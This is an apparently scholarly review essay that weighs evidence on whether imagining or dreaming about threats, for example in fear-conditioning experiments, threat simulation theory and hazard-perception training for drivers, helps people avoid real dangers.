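Participants came to rate the face that preceded the unpleasant image as more unpleasant and threatening than the others. When they saw it, their hearts also beat more slowly and they startled more strongly than when they saw the other faces. People could adjust their ratings to please an experimenter, but would find it much harder to fake a startle reflex.

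*Imagery-based fear conditioning enhances the late positive potential* (Panitz and Mueller, 2026) compared 24 people who imagined shocks with 24 who received them. Both groups came to fear the face that preceded the shock, and both showed a larger late positive potential to it, a slow electrical response at the scalp that grows when a picture matters to the viewer. Only the group that received shocks sweated more at the face or showed a clear slowing of the heart in the last seconds before the shock was due. Panitz and Mueller suggest that imagined and real harms change people's evaluation of a cue to a similar degree, but that the body prepares only for an external threat.

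The effect on reported fear was about twice as large with real shocks as with imagined ones, and the test for a difference between the groups was inconclusive, so calling the two effects similar would overstate the evidence.

People may also have disliked the face without thinking it dangerous, because it signaled that they would have to imagine pain for three seconds. They could dread this while knowing that no shock would come, which would explain why they did not sweat. If so, they had learned to fear a thought, which they could avoid by thinking about something else. To find out whether imagining harm changes what people do about a real threat, an experimenter has to give them an action to take.

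### Avoidance after one imagined shock

Krypotos, Mertens and colleagues (2020), in *Induction of conditioned avoidance via mental imagery*, did this, in what is probably the closest human test of whether rehearsal teaches avoidance. Their first experiment had 66 participants and went as follows:

1. Participants saw three coloured squares, three times each. A shock followed square A but never B or C.
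2. They learned that pressing the space bar cancelled the shock after A. The instructions told them to press only when they expected a shock.
3. Through headphones, 34 of them heard a script asking them to imagine that B appeared and a shock followed, and that their hearts raced and their hands began to sweat. The other 32 imagined B followed by a neutral tone, and feeling calm.
4. All three squares then appeared four times each, without shocks, and participants could press the bar.

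People who had imagined the shock pressed the space bar more often for B than for C, a difference of medium size. People who had imagined the tone did not reliably do so. The shock group also reported more fear of B and more strongly expected a shock after it. They had learned to avoid B even though no shock had ever followed it and the script had not mentioned the space bar.

In a second experiment with 60 people, the blue square (B) appeared six times, and one group imagined a shock each time while the other imagined a tone. This time the shock group avoided B no more than the tone group did, and the data were about nine times more likely if imagery made no difference than if it did. Krypotos and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the fear faded during the repeated imagining. Participants also saw that no real shock followed the square, which may have outweighed what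 they imagined.

A simpler explanation for the first result is that people took the script as a hint. They were in an experiment with coloured squares and shocks, and the experimenter had just described a shock following the blue square. Krypotos and colleagues reply that the script didn't mention avoidance, and that a hint would not easily explain the second experiment. Neither reply is convincing. Participants already knew what the space bar did, so the script didn't need to mention avoidance. The second script only asked them to imagine a shock when they saw the square, and didn't describe a shock following it. People who took the scripts as hints would therefore have shown the same pattern of results.

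Krypotos and colleagues propose comparing a group that is only told that a shock follows a square with a group that also vividly imagines the shock. This would show whether imagining the shock has an effect beyond that of being told about it.

Two other features limit the result. Pressing the bar had no downside, so even a faint suspicion was enough reason to press it. People might have stopped pressing it if each press had cost them money. Everyone had also already felt the shock, so the experiment tested the second degree of novelty, a known harm linked to a new cue. Krypotos and colleagues acknowledge that people seem to need experience of the harm itself. In Panitz and Mueller's experiment, the imagery group received no shocks, but nobody asked whether they had felt one before, and all of them presumably knew what pain was like.

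### Keeping an old fear alive

Evidence also suggests that rehearsal helps maintain fears that began with a real event. Mertens and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and Davey (1990), in which 24 people learned that a cue predicted a loud tone. Those who then repeatedly imagined the tone kept sweating in response to the cue. Those who imagined a cat meowing did not, nor did those who imagined someone trying to stick a needle into their eye. To preserve the fear, people therefore had to rehearse the harm that the cue predicted, rather than just something upsetting.

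In another experiment that Mertens and colleagues review, Joos and colleagues (2012) had 33 people rehearse outside the laboratory. The participants had seen one face followed by a scream and another followed by a loud noise. For a week, text messages prompted them three times a day to think back to one of these pairings. Those who rehearsed the scream stayed more afraid of the face paired with it than of the other face, but rehearsing the noise had no such effect. This kind of rehearsal is closer to how people dwell on a bad experience in ordinary life, although the researchers measured fear rather than avoidance.

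### Imagining that nothing happens

Rehearsal can also weaken a fear. In an experiment summarised by Mertens and colleagues, Reddan, Wager and Schiller (2018) first taught people that a tone predicted a shock. One group then repeatedly imagined the tone without a shock, a second heard it without a shock, and a third imagined birdsong and rain. Fear, measured by sweating, faded about equally in the first two groups but not in the third.

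A newer study, *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex activity during extinction recall suggests successful extinction learning* (Lyons, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. In it, 28 people learned that two letters predicted a shock, then repeatedly imagined one of the letters, but not the other, without a shock. When they saw both letters again, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps to control fear, was more active for the letter they had imagined. But they reported equal fear of both letters, and their sweating did not differ reliably either. Lyons and colleagues interpret the brain activity as a sign of successful extinction, which is hard to accept when fear was no lower for the imagined letter. By this stage, people put the chance of a shock near zero for both letters, so there may have been little left for the imagining to improve.

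Thinking about a cue may be enough to reduce fear of it, even without a vivid mental image. In *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction*, Monzel, Agren and colleagues (2025) compared 30 people with aphantasia, who can't form mental images at will, with 30 people who imagined normally and 30 who stared at a bright screen to disrupt their imagery. Fear of the cue faded in all three groups. However, the study had no comparison group that thought about something else, so some of the fear may have faded on its own.

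Mental images may matter more for creating fear than for removing it. Monzel and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with aphantasia, who form few or no mental images, showed a weaker bodily response than others to frightening stories but a normal one to frightening pictures. If mental images do help create fear, differences in their vividness could explain why some people learn more than others from imagined harms.

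It is odd that imagined extinction works, because people who imagine hearing a tone without a shock decide how each episode ends, and so get no evidence that the tone has become safe. Actually hearing the tone without a shock would give them such evidence each time.

Sutton's Dyna would also learn from such episodes. Suppose the tone has a value of −10, and each episode moves that value a fifth of the way towards the imagined outcome. Ten episodes that end in safety, worth 0, bring it to about −1, while ten that end in a shock worth −10 leave it unchanged. The value would change in the same way whether or not the shock device is still on. Imagining safe outcomes could therefore help someone who fears a threat that has passed, but would be dangerous for someone who still faces it.

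### Exposure and imagery rehearsal therapy

In imaginal exposure, patients relive a frightening memory in detail, often aloud and many times. According to *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, therapists use imagery for exposures that would be unethical or impossible in real life, such as traumatic memories and the worst-case futures that trouble people with generalised anxiety disorder. The effect of the imagining alone is hard to measure because, as Monzel and colleagues note, therapists usually combine it with discussion or with visits to feared places.

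Richard Bryant and colleagues isolated the effect of imaginal exposure better than most studies have in a 2003 trial with 58 people who had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They randomly assigned participants to eight sessions of imaginal exposure, the same exposure with training in how to challenge unhelpful beliefs, or supportive counselling. Symptoms fell more in both exposure groups than in the counselling group. The counselling group also had a therapist's attention, so attention alone can't explain the difference.

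In imagery rehearsal therapy for nightmares, patients change a nightmare in any way they like and then rehearse the new version while awake. In 2001, Barry Krakow and colleagues reported a trial with 168 women who had survived sexual assault, most of whom had PTSD. Those who received the therapy had fewer nightmares afterwards than those on a waiting list. But people on a waiting list receive no attention and have no reason to expect improvement. Joan Cook and colleagues (2010) found that the therapy did no better than an equally credible course on managing sleep and nightmares in 124 male Vietnam veterans with PTSD. This may be because the veterans had lived with their nightmares for decades, but the result also suggests that some of the benefit in the earlier trial came from something other than the rehearsal.

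Feeling better during an exercise doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. In *Enhancing extinction with response prevention via imagery-based counterconditioning* (Hendrikx, Krypotos and Engelhard, 2021), people learned to avoid a cue and then faced it when they could not avoid it. Some of them imagined something positive while they faced it, which reduced their distress at the time. When they could avoid the cue again, they did so as much as people who had not used positive imagery.

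### Why the same rehearsal can raise or lower fear

The obvious explanation for these opposite effects is how the imagined episode ends. People who imagine a cue followed by harm tend to become or remain afraid of the cue, while people who imagine it without any harm may become less afraid. Imagining that they cope could be more useful, because it can teach a response as well as a feeling. A driver who imagines skidding on ice and crashing learns at most that ice is dangerous, while one who imagines steering out of the skid also rehearses what to do, as pilots and athletes do when they practise mentally.

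What people imagine can also change their fear in the moment. In *Mental imagery can generate and regulate acquired differential fear conditioned reactivity* (2022), Greening, Lee and colleagues taught 13 people to fear one pattern and not another. Imagining the safe pattern while looking at the dangerous one reduced their fear, and imagining the dangerous pattern while looking at the safe one increased it. The group was very small, and the experiment doesn't show that imagining the patterns led to any lasting learning.

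Imaginal exposure doesn't fit this explanation. Patients relive an assault or a crash as it happened, including the bad ending, but their fear tends to fall. If the ending alone determined whether fear rose or fell, exposure should make patients worse.

One possible resolution is that the patient may be learning that remembering the crash is safe, which is different from learning that the road is safe. The crash still happens in the memory, but nothing terrible follows when the patient recalls it in the therapist's office. Monzel and colleagues describe a related view, in which exposure works by disproving the patient's expectations. They also cite a meta-analysis that found no clear evidence that patients who feel more emotion during exposure do better, which counts against the idea that patients just need to feel the fear until it wears out.

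The same distinction may explain why exposure and Joos's text messages have different effects. A brief reminder to think back to a face and a scream reinforces the link between them, and the rehearsal ends before the person can notice that nothing else happens. This is a guess, because no experiment here varied the length of rehearsal and its ending separately.

### Worry and reliving

If rehearsing threats usually made people safer, people who do it constantly should be unusually well prepared. Chronic worry and PTSD suggest otherwise.

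People with generalised anxiety disorder spend much of their time worrying about what might go wrong. In 2020, Lucas LaFreniere and Michelle Newman reported on 29 people with the disorder who wrote down their worries and then tracked what happened. About 91% of the worries did not come true. The worries were therefore poor forecasts, but this figure alone can't show that worrying was useless, because a worry may also fail to come true when it prompts someone to prevent the harm, for example by having their brakes checked.

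The psychologist Thomas Borkovec proposed that worry persists because it consists mostly of words, which keep a person from picturing the disaster fully, so the fear doesn't fade. Monzel and colleagues' results make this less convincing, because fear of their cue faded even in people who could not picture it. Worry may also persist because it rarely reaches an ending. Someone who goes from "what if I lose my job?" to "what if I lose the house?" never rehearses what they would do. Under the gain-times-need rule, this kind of worry has no gain, because the person never finds a better action.

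In PTSD, the rehearsal is involuntary. People relive the event in intrusive memories and flashbacks, often when they encounter something that was present at the time. Ordinary threat learning may be enough to produce such memories. Espinosa, Bonsall and colleagues, in *Pavlovian threat conditioning can generate intrusive memories that persist over time*, report that pairing cues with something aversive in the laboratory can leave people with lasting intrusive memories. People with PTSD often avoid reminders of the event rather than dangers. A crash survivor may avoid the junction, the smell of petrol and films with car chases, although avoiding the films does not prevent another crash.

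People with these disorders can rehearse threats for years without any obvious gain in safety, but that doesn't mean the rehearsal caused their problems. A worse trauma could cause both more reliving and more avoidance, or fear could come first and produce the worry. Treatment trials don't settle this, because a therapy can relieve a problem without acting on its original cause. The trials also measured symptoms, not whether patients became better or worse at avoiding real dangers. And clinics see the people for whom rehearsal has gone badly, not those who imagined a kitchen fire once, bought an extinguisher and stopped thinking about it.

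### Telling imagined events from real ones

A person who rehearses a danger has to remember later that it was a rehearsal. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed in 1981 that people do this by judging the qualities of a memory. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and details of time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the effort of imagining them. These differences are matters of degree, so people can mistake an event they imagined vividly and effortlessly for one that happened.

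People can confuse what they imagine with what they see even before memory is involved. Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming (2023) asked people to imagine a striped pattern while they looked at visual noise that sometimes contained a faint real one. People were more likely to report a real pattern when they were imagining the same pattern than when imagining a different one. The brain seems to add the imagined signal to the real one and treat the result as real if it is strong enough. This rarely causes mistakes, because imagery is usually weaker than sight.

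Such mistakes could distort people's sense of how common a danger is. In an experiment that Johnson, Raye and others published in 1979, people saw some pictures and imagined them varying numbers of times. The more often they had imagined a picture, the more often they thought they had seen it, especially if they had good imagery. The pictures were harmless, but the same error would matter for the driver who imagines a crash on every fifth trip. To reweight those rehearsals, the driver has to know which trips were imaginary. A driver who remembers a few of the imagined crashes as real will overestimate the danger of the road, and vivid imagery will make the error worse.

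## Dream studies: do nightmares prepare people for danger?

People who picture a crash while awake usually know that they are imagining it. Dreamers hardly ever do, so a pursuer in a dream seems real and the dreamer runs. If practice works better the more it resembles the real thing, dreams should be a good place to practise. Revonsuo (2000), in *The reinterpretation of dreams*, argued that they evolved for this purpose. His threat simulation theory makes five claims:

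1. Dreams contain more danger than waking life does.
2. Real danger brings on more of these dreams.
3. Dreamers respond to the danger in ways that would make sense if they were awake.
4. This practice makes people better at noticing and avoiding danger, even if they forget the dream.
5. Among early humans, whose lives were short and dangerous, people who practised in this way left more descendants.

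The theory depends on all five. Researchers have gathered thousands of dream reports that bear on the first three, but much less evidence on the fourth, which determines whether dreaming teaches avoidance.

### Are dreams more dangerous than life?

*Threat Simulation* (Valli, 2008), a thesis that Revonsuo supervised, describes 39 Finnish students who kept a diary of their dreams and their days for two weeks. About 73% of their 419 dream reports contained a threat, compared with 15% of their 490 daily logs. No log described a life-threatening event, but 22% of the threats in dreams would have endangered the dreamer's life.

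Valli counted assaults and chases as threats, but also failures, mishaps and dangers to strangers, and 47% of the threats in the students' dreams were minor. The daily logs were also short, at about 52 words for a whole day against 145 for a dream. A dream report contained 6.6 times as many threats as a daily log, but only about 2.4 times as many per word. Someone who sums up a day in fifty words will probably leave out a missed bus but is very unlikely to leave out a life-threatening event, so the difference in severe threats is more convincing.

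Selective recall is also a problem for dream diaries. Valli's students remembered between two and five dreams a week, but Valli estimates that people have about 23 in rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep alone, the stage when dreams are usually most vivid. If frightening dreams wake people more often or are easier to remember, diaries will exaggerate how much danger dreams contain. Sterpenich, Perogamvros and colleagues (2019), in *Fear in dreams and in wakefulness*, note that some studies have found mostly negative emotions in dreams, while others have found a balance of positive and negative emotions or even mostly joy.

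A stricter definition gives much lower figures. In *Threat in dreams*, Malcolm-Smith, Solms and colleagues (2008) looked for realistic threats to survival and found them in fewer than 20% of dreams. Valli replies that this is still a lot. If people have about 1,200 REM dreams a year and only 8.7% contain such a threat, they face about 105 serious dangers a year in their sleep, far more than most people meet while awake. This assumes that forgotten dreams contain threats as often as remembered ones, but the argument would still hold if the estimate were several times too high.

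Dreams also contain dangers that the dreamer has never faced. In Valli's three student samples, between 21% and 33% of the threats were possible but very unlikely for a Nordic student, such as wars or attacks by exotic animals. The students presumably knew about these from the news and other media. Another 4% to 8% came from fantasy or fiction. So people do rehearse harms that they know only from description, the third degree of novelty, without an experimenter's script, though this doesn't show that they learn anything from it.

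### Do real dangers bring on such dreams?

In *The threat simulation theory of the evolutionary function of dreaming* (2005), Valli, Revonsuo and colleagues compared children who had lived through very different amounts of danger. The children wrote down their dreams for a week.

| Group | Children | Dream reports | Reports with a threat | Words per report | Words spent on threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
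| Severely traumatised Kurdish children | 64 | 331 | 79.5% | 54.5 | 61% |
| Less traumatised Kurdish children | 53 | 216 | 55.6% | 29.2 | 42% |
| Finnish children | 70 | 216 | 31.0% | 24.7 | 20% |

The Finnish children were more than three years younger on average and differed from the others in language and culture, so comparing the two Kurdish groups is fairer. But the severely traumatised Kurdish children wrote reports almost twice as long as those of the less traumatised children, which gave them more chance to mention threats. They described about 1.9 threats per hundred words, compared with about 2.3 for the less traumatised children. However, they spent a much larger share of their words on threats, which report length doesn't easily explain. Trauma may therefore make danger take up more of a dream, as well as making dangerous dreams more common.

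Valli also reports a similar study of Palestinian children, in which the difference was smaller. Threats appeared in 59% of dreams from 235 traumatised children and 48% of dreams from 121 others.

Malcolm-Smith and colleagues found the opposite pattern in adults. They asked students in a high-crime part of South Africa and a low-crime part of Wales to report their most recent dream. The South Africans were much more likely to have been in mortal danger recently in real life, but only 8.7% of their dreams contained a realistic physical threat, compared with 18.6% of the Welsh students' dreams.

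Revonsuo and Valli (2008) responded to this study in *How to test the threat-simulation theory*, and Valli's thesis sets out their objections. One is that a single dream, which the student may recall weeks later, is weak evidence of what that student usually dreams about. This is true, but such random error would tend to hide a difference between the groups, not reverse it.

A better reason to doubt the result is that it depends on few dreams. The percentages and the published test correspond to 16 threatening dreams out of 185 in South Africa and 19 out of 102 in Wales. Malcolm-Smith and Solms had earlier used the same method with 401 South African students and found threats to the dreamer's physical safety in 21% of dreams. If 21% is nearer the true South African rate, the difference between the countries disappears.

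Severe trauma probably leads to more threatening dreams, but living with a high crime rate may not. Neither finding favors threat simulation theory much over other theories, because almost any theory of dreaming allows people to dream about the worst things that have happened to them.

### Do dreamers respond sensibly?

Valli's students reacted actively to about half of the threats in their dreams. Valli rated these reactions in two samples and judged that over 90% would have been reasonable in waking life. Students who met an attacker usually ran, hid or fought, and rarely escaped by flying.

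These reactions often failed. Across the three student samples, between 37% and 54% of threats played out in full, while the dreamer or someone else averted only 22% to 32%. The rest broke off or had no clear ending. Dreamers who acted did better than those who stayed passive. The theory predicts that severely traumatised Kurdish children should have the most active rehearsal system, but they reacted to about the same share of threats as the other children.

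Recurrent dreams should be a strong case for the theory, since they repeat the same rehearsal. *Evolutionary function of dreams* (Zadra, Desjardins and Marcotte, 2006) analysed 212 of them. Two thirds contained a threat, usually a dangerous one aimed at the dreamer, and dreamers tended to defend themselves sensibly. However, fewer than 15% showed a realistic, probable situation that mattered for survival or reproduction, and dreamers rarely escaped. *Recurrent dreams* (Valli and Revonsuo, 2006) replies that most recurrent dreams still look like threat rehearsal and that a minority have some other origin.

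The failed escapes are a bigger problem than that reply suggests. A Dyna agent that imagined running away and being caught every time would lower its estimate of the value of running away. For the dreams to help, the dreamer would have to learn from making the response while ignoring how it turned out. This is possible, since repeating a movement might make it faster whatever happens next, and dreamers may also get practice in spotting threats. But Dyna doesn't learn this way, and the theory needs evidence that dreams produce this kind of learning.

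Some evidence suggests that dreamed actions resemble real ones in the brain. In REM sleep behaviour disorder, people lose the paralysis that normally keeps dreamers still, and they kick, punch or leap out of bed. Valli cites a study in which 87% of patients explained their movements as defence against an attack. This suggests that the dreaming brain can prepare real defensive movements. It doesn't show that the movements improve with practice. In another study Valli describes, violent movements did not always coincide with violent dreams.

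### Exam dreams and better grades

None of the studies described here shows that people avoid a real danger better after dreaming about it. The studies of waking performance mostly concern exams, mazes and games.

In *Will students pass a competitive exam that they failed in their dreams?* (2014), Isabelle Arnulf and colleagues asked students who took the entrance exam for medical school about their dreams. Of 2,324 students, 719 answered the questionnaire. Those who reported dreaming about the exam the night before got better marks, and those who had dreamed about it more often during the term also did slightly better. Problems appeared in 78% of the dreams from the night before, mostly being late or forgetting answers.

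The correlation between marks and the frequency of exam dreams was 0.1, so dream frequency accounted for about 1% of the variation in marks. *Does dreaming of exam failure affect your real-life chances of success?* (Jarrett, 2014) reports that marks were much more strongly related to previous academic achievement. Students who dreamed of problems also did no better than those who dreamed of success, although rehearsing problems should help if the theory is right.

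Hard-working students may think about the exam more, which would give them both better marks and more exam dreams. Arnulf's group also contacted the students after the exam, so how well it went could have affected what they remembered of their dreams.

Some students said they woke from these dreams worried about a gap in their knowledge and went to fill it. This may be a benefit of dreaming, but the learning happened while they were awake and depended on remembering the dream.

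### Dreaming of a maze

In 2010, Erin Wamsley and colleagues trained 99 people to find their way through a virtual maze and tested them again five hours later. About half napped in between. The nappers who reported dreaming about the maze improved much more than the other nappers. Among the people who stayed awake, those who thought about the maze did not improve more than the rest.

*Impact of Pre-Sleep Visual Media Exposure on Dreams* notes that only about 8% of the nappers reported clearly maze-related dreams, which amounts to four people. These four had also done poorly on the first test, so they had more room to improve and would probably have done better the second time even without a dream. Struggling with the maze may have made them dream about it.

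*Incorporation of fragmented visuo-olfactory episodic memory into dreams* reviews later experiments with tasks ranging from learning a foreign language to playing the computer game Doom. Five found better memory in people who dreamed about what they had learned, but the results overall were inconsistent. A 2023 meta-analysis of 16 studies, cited in *Experimentally inducing dreams of remote emotional memory*, found a link between dreaming about a task and remembering it. The link seems to be stronger for dreams outside REM sleep. This fits poorly with threat simulation theory, whose supporters think full, realistic dreams happen mainly in REM sleep.

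The theory's fourth claim also makes these comparisons hard to interpret. If forgotten dreams work as well as remembered ones, some people who report no maze dream have had the same practice as those who report one, so comparing the two groups could miss a real benefit. The comparison could also show a false benefit if people who remember their dreams differ in some other way that affects learning.

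### Hunted in a video game

The closest test of the theory is *Dream content and slow waves benefit prey against predator* (Brandão, Scott and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 15 pairs of people played a shooting game against each other. One player, the "predator", had a shotgun and tried to kill the other. The "prey" had no gun and tried to collect first-aid kits without getting killed. After 45 minutes, both could nap for up to 130 minutes. They then described anything they had dreamed and played again.

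Among the ten prey players who had dreamed, scores improved more the more their dreams concerned the game, with a correlation of 0.86. The dreams of the six predators who had dreamed showed no reliable relation to their scores. Brandão and colleagues suggest that dreams may help most when someone faces a threat they cannot control.

Their more detailed results fit the theory less well. Dreaming specifically about being the prey was not reliably related to improvement, though it is the obvious thing to rehearse. The score combined kills, deaths and first-aid kits. Between rounds the prey collected more kits, but their number of deaths did not change reliably. The prey may have learned their way around the building, as in the maze studies, without getting better at avoiding the predator.

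Even a high correlation is weak evidence with only ten dreamers. The study also had no group that stayed awake, so thinking about the game for two hours might have worked just as well. Players who died in the game lost only points.

### Dream fear and waking fear

Sterpenich and colleagues studied emotion instead of skill. In their second study, 89 people kept a dream diary for a week and then saw unpleasant and neutral images in a brain scanner. In people who had more fear in their dreams, the amygdala, insula and midcingulate cortex, which react to threat, responded less to the unpleasant images. Their medial prefrontal cortex, which helps to control fear, was more active.

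It is unclear whether this finding supports threat simulation theory. Reacting less to a harmless picture is probably healthy, but reacting less to a real predator might not be. The study did not measure avoidance. It also compared different people, so calm people may just differ from others in both their dreams and their reactions.

Following the same people over several days removes some of that problem. Sikka, Engelbrektsson and colleagues (2022), in *Negative dream affect is associated with next-day affect level*, did this with 40 people, who reported their dreams each morning for five days and then looked at neutral and negative pictures. People's mood the next day was related to how unpleasant their dreams were, but how strongly they reacted to the pictures and how well they could calm themselves were not. If one night of frightening dreams prepares people for the next day, this experiment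 should have had some chance of showing it, although ordinary bad dreams may be too mild and five days too short.

### Putting the danger into the dream

To show that dreaming teaches avoidance, an experimenter has to influence what people dream. Preventing dreams is a poor substitute because it disrupts sleep. Valli describes an experiment in which rats deprived of REM sleep spent more time in the open, froze less and were less likely to bury a threatening object. Their defences were clearly weaker, but sleep loss has many effects on rats besides preventing dreams, and nobody knows what the rats would have dreamed.

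Lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, can practise on purpose. In an experiment by Tadas Stumbrys, Daniel Erlacher and Michael Schredl (2016), people who practised a sequence of finger taps in a lucid dream improved about as much as those who practised it physically or in their imagination. This is some of the best evidence that practice in a dream can carry over to waking life. But someone in a nightmare, unlike a lucid dreamer, doesn't know that the danger isn't real and can't choose the right response. Lucid dreaming is also rare and difficult to produce on demand, which makes large trials hard.

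Targeted dream incubation, which suggests a theme to people as they fall asleep, works with ordinary sleepers and readily produces short dreams on that theme at the start of sleep. In a pilot study, *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset can influence later dream content*, Haar Horowitz, Konkoly and colleagues (2026) found that the theme can also appear later, in REM sleep. Other recent experiments have tried to make people dream of an old personal memory or a virtual-reality experience. None of these studies tested dreams about threats.

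The same methods could test avoidance. Everyone could learn which of several routes through a virtual building leads to a painful but harmless shock. Before a nap, one group would hear prompts about the building and another would hear prompts about a beach. A third group would stay awake and think about the building for the same length of time, because rehearsal might help without dreaming. Afterwards, the researchers would count each group's shocks and needless detours. To reach the second degree of novelty, the test could start from an entrance that nobody had used.

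### Would it have helped early humans?

Valli estimates that an early human would have dreamed of more than 25,000 threats between the ages of six and twenty. Valli got this figure by multiplying the rate of threats in modern students' remembered dreams by an estimate of how often people dream. It shows that dreams could have provided plenty of practice, but not whether that practice helped.

Valli also argues that dreams contain the dangers early humans would have benefited from rehearsing. Aggression and accidents are common in dreams, and both threatened early humans. Infectious disease was also a major cause of death, but illness makes up only 3% to 8% of the threats in students' dreams. Valli's explanation is that people could do little to avoid infection, so rehearsing it would have been pointless. That may be right, but it makes the argument hard to disprove, because frequent dreams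 of illness would also have counted as support, as a match with the ancestral environment.

Dreams during the COVID-19 pandemic make this explanation look weaker. Brandão and colleagues cite research finding that dreams became more concerned with contamination and cleanliness. *Dreaming during the COVID-19 pandemic* interprets pandemic dreams as support for threat simulation, but they fit at least as well with the simpler idea that people dream about whatever is worrying them.

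### Rival explanations

That simpler idea, the continuity hypothesis, is that dreams reflect people's waking concerns. It explains why traumatised children dream of violence and students dream of exams. In *Presleep Ruminating on Intrusive Thoughts Increased the Possibility of Dreaming*, people who dwelt on intrusive thoughts before sleep were more likely to dream of threatening events. The hypothesis can also explain dreams that are more dangerous than daily life, because they may match what people fear instead of what happens to them. Valli compared dreams with daily events, but comparing them with daily worries would be a better test, since someone can worry about a car crash every day without ever having one.

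Valli objects that dreams are too selective to passively reflect life. Some common activities hardly appear in them, while threats appear often. A continuity theorist can answer that people care more about threats than about routine activities, but that answer could fit almost any dream content unless researchers independently measure what each person cares about.

Domhoff (2018) goes further and suggests that dreaming is an accidental by-product of recent evolutionary changes in the brain. The philosopher Owen Flanagan had earlier argued that dreams are a side effect of sleep, which has functions of its own. On this view, people can still use their dreams, as the students who got up and revised did, but evolution didn't favour dreaming for that reason.

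Tore Nielsen and Ross Levin proposed that dreams help fears fade. A dream may take one part of a frightening memory, such as the dog that bit someone, and place it in a setting where nothing bad happened. This would work like extinction, and a nightmare that wakes the dreamer would mean the process had failed. Imagery rehearsal therapy fits this idea, since patients change the nightmare instead of repeating it.

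In *Evidence for an emotional adaptive function of dreams*, David Samson and colleagues looked for signs of such a process by comparing 896 dreams from 234 people. Some were from two foraging peoples, the BaYaka of the Republic of the Congo and the Hadza of Tanzania, and others were from wealthier countries. BaYaka and Hadza dreams contained more threat, but the Hadza's contained little negative emotion, and the BaYaka's often involved their community. Samson and colleagues conclude that these dreams may calm people by linking threats with social support. The extra threat also fits Revonsuo's theory, since foragers face more of the dangers he had in mind. But counting emotional words can't show that anyone felt calmer afterwards, and people in different cultures may describe their feelings differently.

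Revonsuo, Valli and Jarno Tuominen have since proposed a social version of simulation theory, in which dreams rehearse dealings with other people. Valli had earlier raised a good objection to this kind of theory in her thesis. People get plenty of social practice while awake, at little risk, so it isn't clear why they would need more at night. Threats are different because practising with a real one can be fatal.

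A machine learning program that trains too long on a narrow set of examples may learn their accidental details and then fail on new ones. Engineers often prevent this problem, called overfitting, by distorting the examples or adding noise. In his overfitting hypothesis (2021), Erik Hoel suggests that strange dreams protect the brain in the same way after a day of repetitive experience. The unrealistic threats in recurrent dreams are a weakness for Revonsuo's theory, but Hoel believes strangeness is what makes dreams useful. His hypothesis also applies most directly to unfamiliar dangers, though it has little direct evidence behind it.

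These accounts differ most clearly in what should happen after a dream:

| Account | Dreams that should help most | What should improve |
|---|---|---|
| Threat simulation | Realistic dreams of danger in which the dreamer responds | Noticing and avoiding that danger |
| Fear extinction | Dreams that place a feared thing in a safe setting | Calmness towards the feared thing |
| Social simulation | Dreams of dealing with other people | Social skills and bonds |
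| Overfitting | Strange dreams that depart from the day's experience | Coping with unfamiliar situations |
| Continuity | No prediction | No prediction |
| By-product | None, except through what people do with a remembered dream | Nothing directly |

A single experiment could separate the two accounts that concern fear. Suppose someone is bitten by a dog and then dreams of dogs. If dreams rehearse avoidance, the dreamer should spot a growling dog sooner and back away faster the next day. If dreams help fear fade, the dreamer should be more willing to walk past a friendly dog. Both could happen, which would be best for the dreamer. An experiment that used only friendly dogs, or measured only fear, could not tell the two effects apart.

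## Trials of mental rehearsal and emergency training

Researchers who study dreams can seldom choose what people rehearse, and they rarely measure how well dreamers later cope with danger. Sports psychologists, driving researchers, hospitals and airlines can do both, but their programmes often mix imagery, simulator practice and instruction, which can teach different things. A pilot who imagines an engine failure can draw only on what they already know. A simulator calculates what each action would cause, so a wrong move can reveal a danger that nobody had mentioned. An instructor can teach the pilot about dangers by describing them. Good results from a mixed programme therefore don't show that the imagining helped.

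### Practising a skill in the mind

Mental practice means going over a task in one's head without moving. In 1994, James Driskell, Carolyn Copper and Aidan Moran combined the results of 35 studies of it. Compared with no practice, mental practice improved performance by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.53), so the average person who practised mentally did better than about 70% of people who did none. Physical practice had a larger effect (d = 0.78), which put the average person ahead of about 78% of those who did not practise.

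Other reviews give similar or lower figures. *The Effects of Mental Practice on Motor Skill Learning and Performance*, an earlier analysis of 60 studies, found an average effect of 0.48, and *The effects of imagery interventions in sports* reports 0.43. *Does mental practice still enhance performance* (Toth and colleagues, 2020) repeated Driskell's analysis with newer studies and again found a benefit, but a small one.

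In Driskell's analysis, mental practice helped more with tasks that demand a lot of thought than with tasks that depend on strength or coordination. Beginners gained more on mental tasks than on physical ones, while experienced people gained about equally on both. This makes sense if people can only rehearse what they already roughly know how to do, since someone who has never served a tennis ball doesn't know what a good serve feels like. The benefit halved after about two weeks, which is a problem for emergency training because a pilot may go a whole career without a real emergency.

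These studies are good evidence that imagery alone can improve later performance. But they mostly concern sports and laboratory skills that people had already tried or seen, and the aim was to perform well rather than to avoid harm.

### Teaching new drivers to spot hazards

Studies of new drivers test more directly whether people can learn to avoid harms they haven't experienced, because most new drivers have never crashed. Hazard-perception training teaches them where danger could appear. Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *The efficacy of hazard perception training and education*, reviewed 57 papers and found that such training made drivers much better at spotting hazards (g = 0.78, a measure similar to d). They could not say how long the skill lasts or whether it carries over to the road. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, notes that none of the 19 studies of young drivers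 in an earlier review looked at crashes.

*Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training* (Thomas, Rilea and colleagues, 2016) examined the effect on crashes of a training program called RAPT. Learners see photographs taken from the driver's seat and click where they would look. In one scene, cars in the next lane hide part of a pedestrian crossing, and the learner should click on the space in front of the first car, where someone could step out. If the learner misses the hazard twice, the program highlights it and explains the danger. In earlier, smaller studies on real roads, trained drivers looked at the right place 64% of the time, compared with 37% for untrained drivers. The benefit extended to situations unlike those in the training.

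The evaluation involved 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their driving test at one of six California licensing offices. Each office alternated weekly between the full program and a comparison version, in which drivers took only the opening test and got no feedback. The training itself lasted about eight minutes. Trained drivers found an average of 2.0 of the nine hazards before training and 6.8 after it, but both tests used the same photographs.

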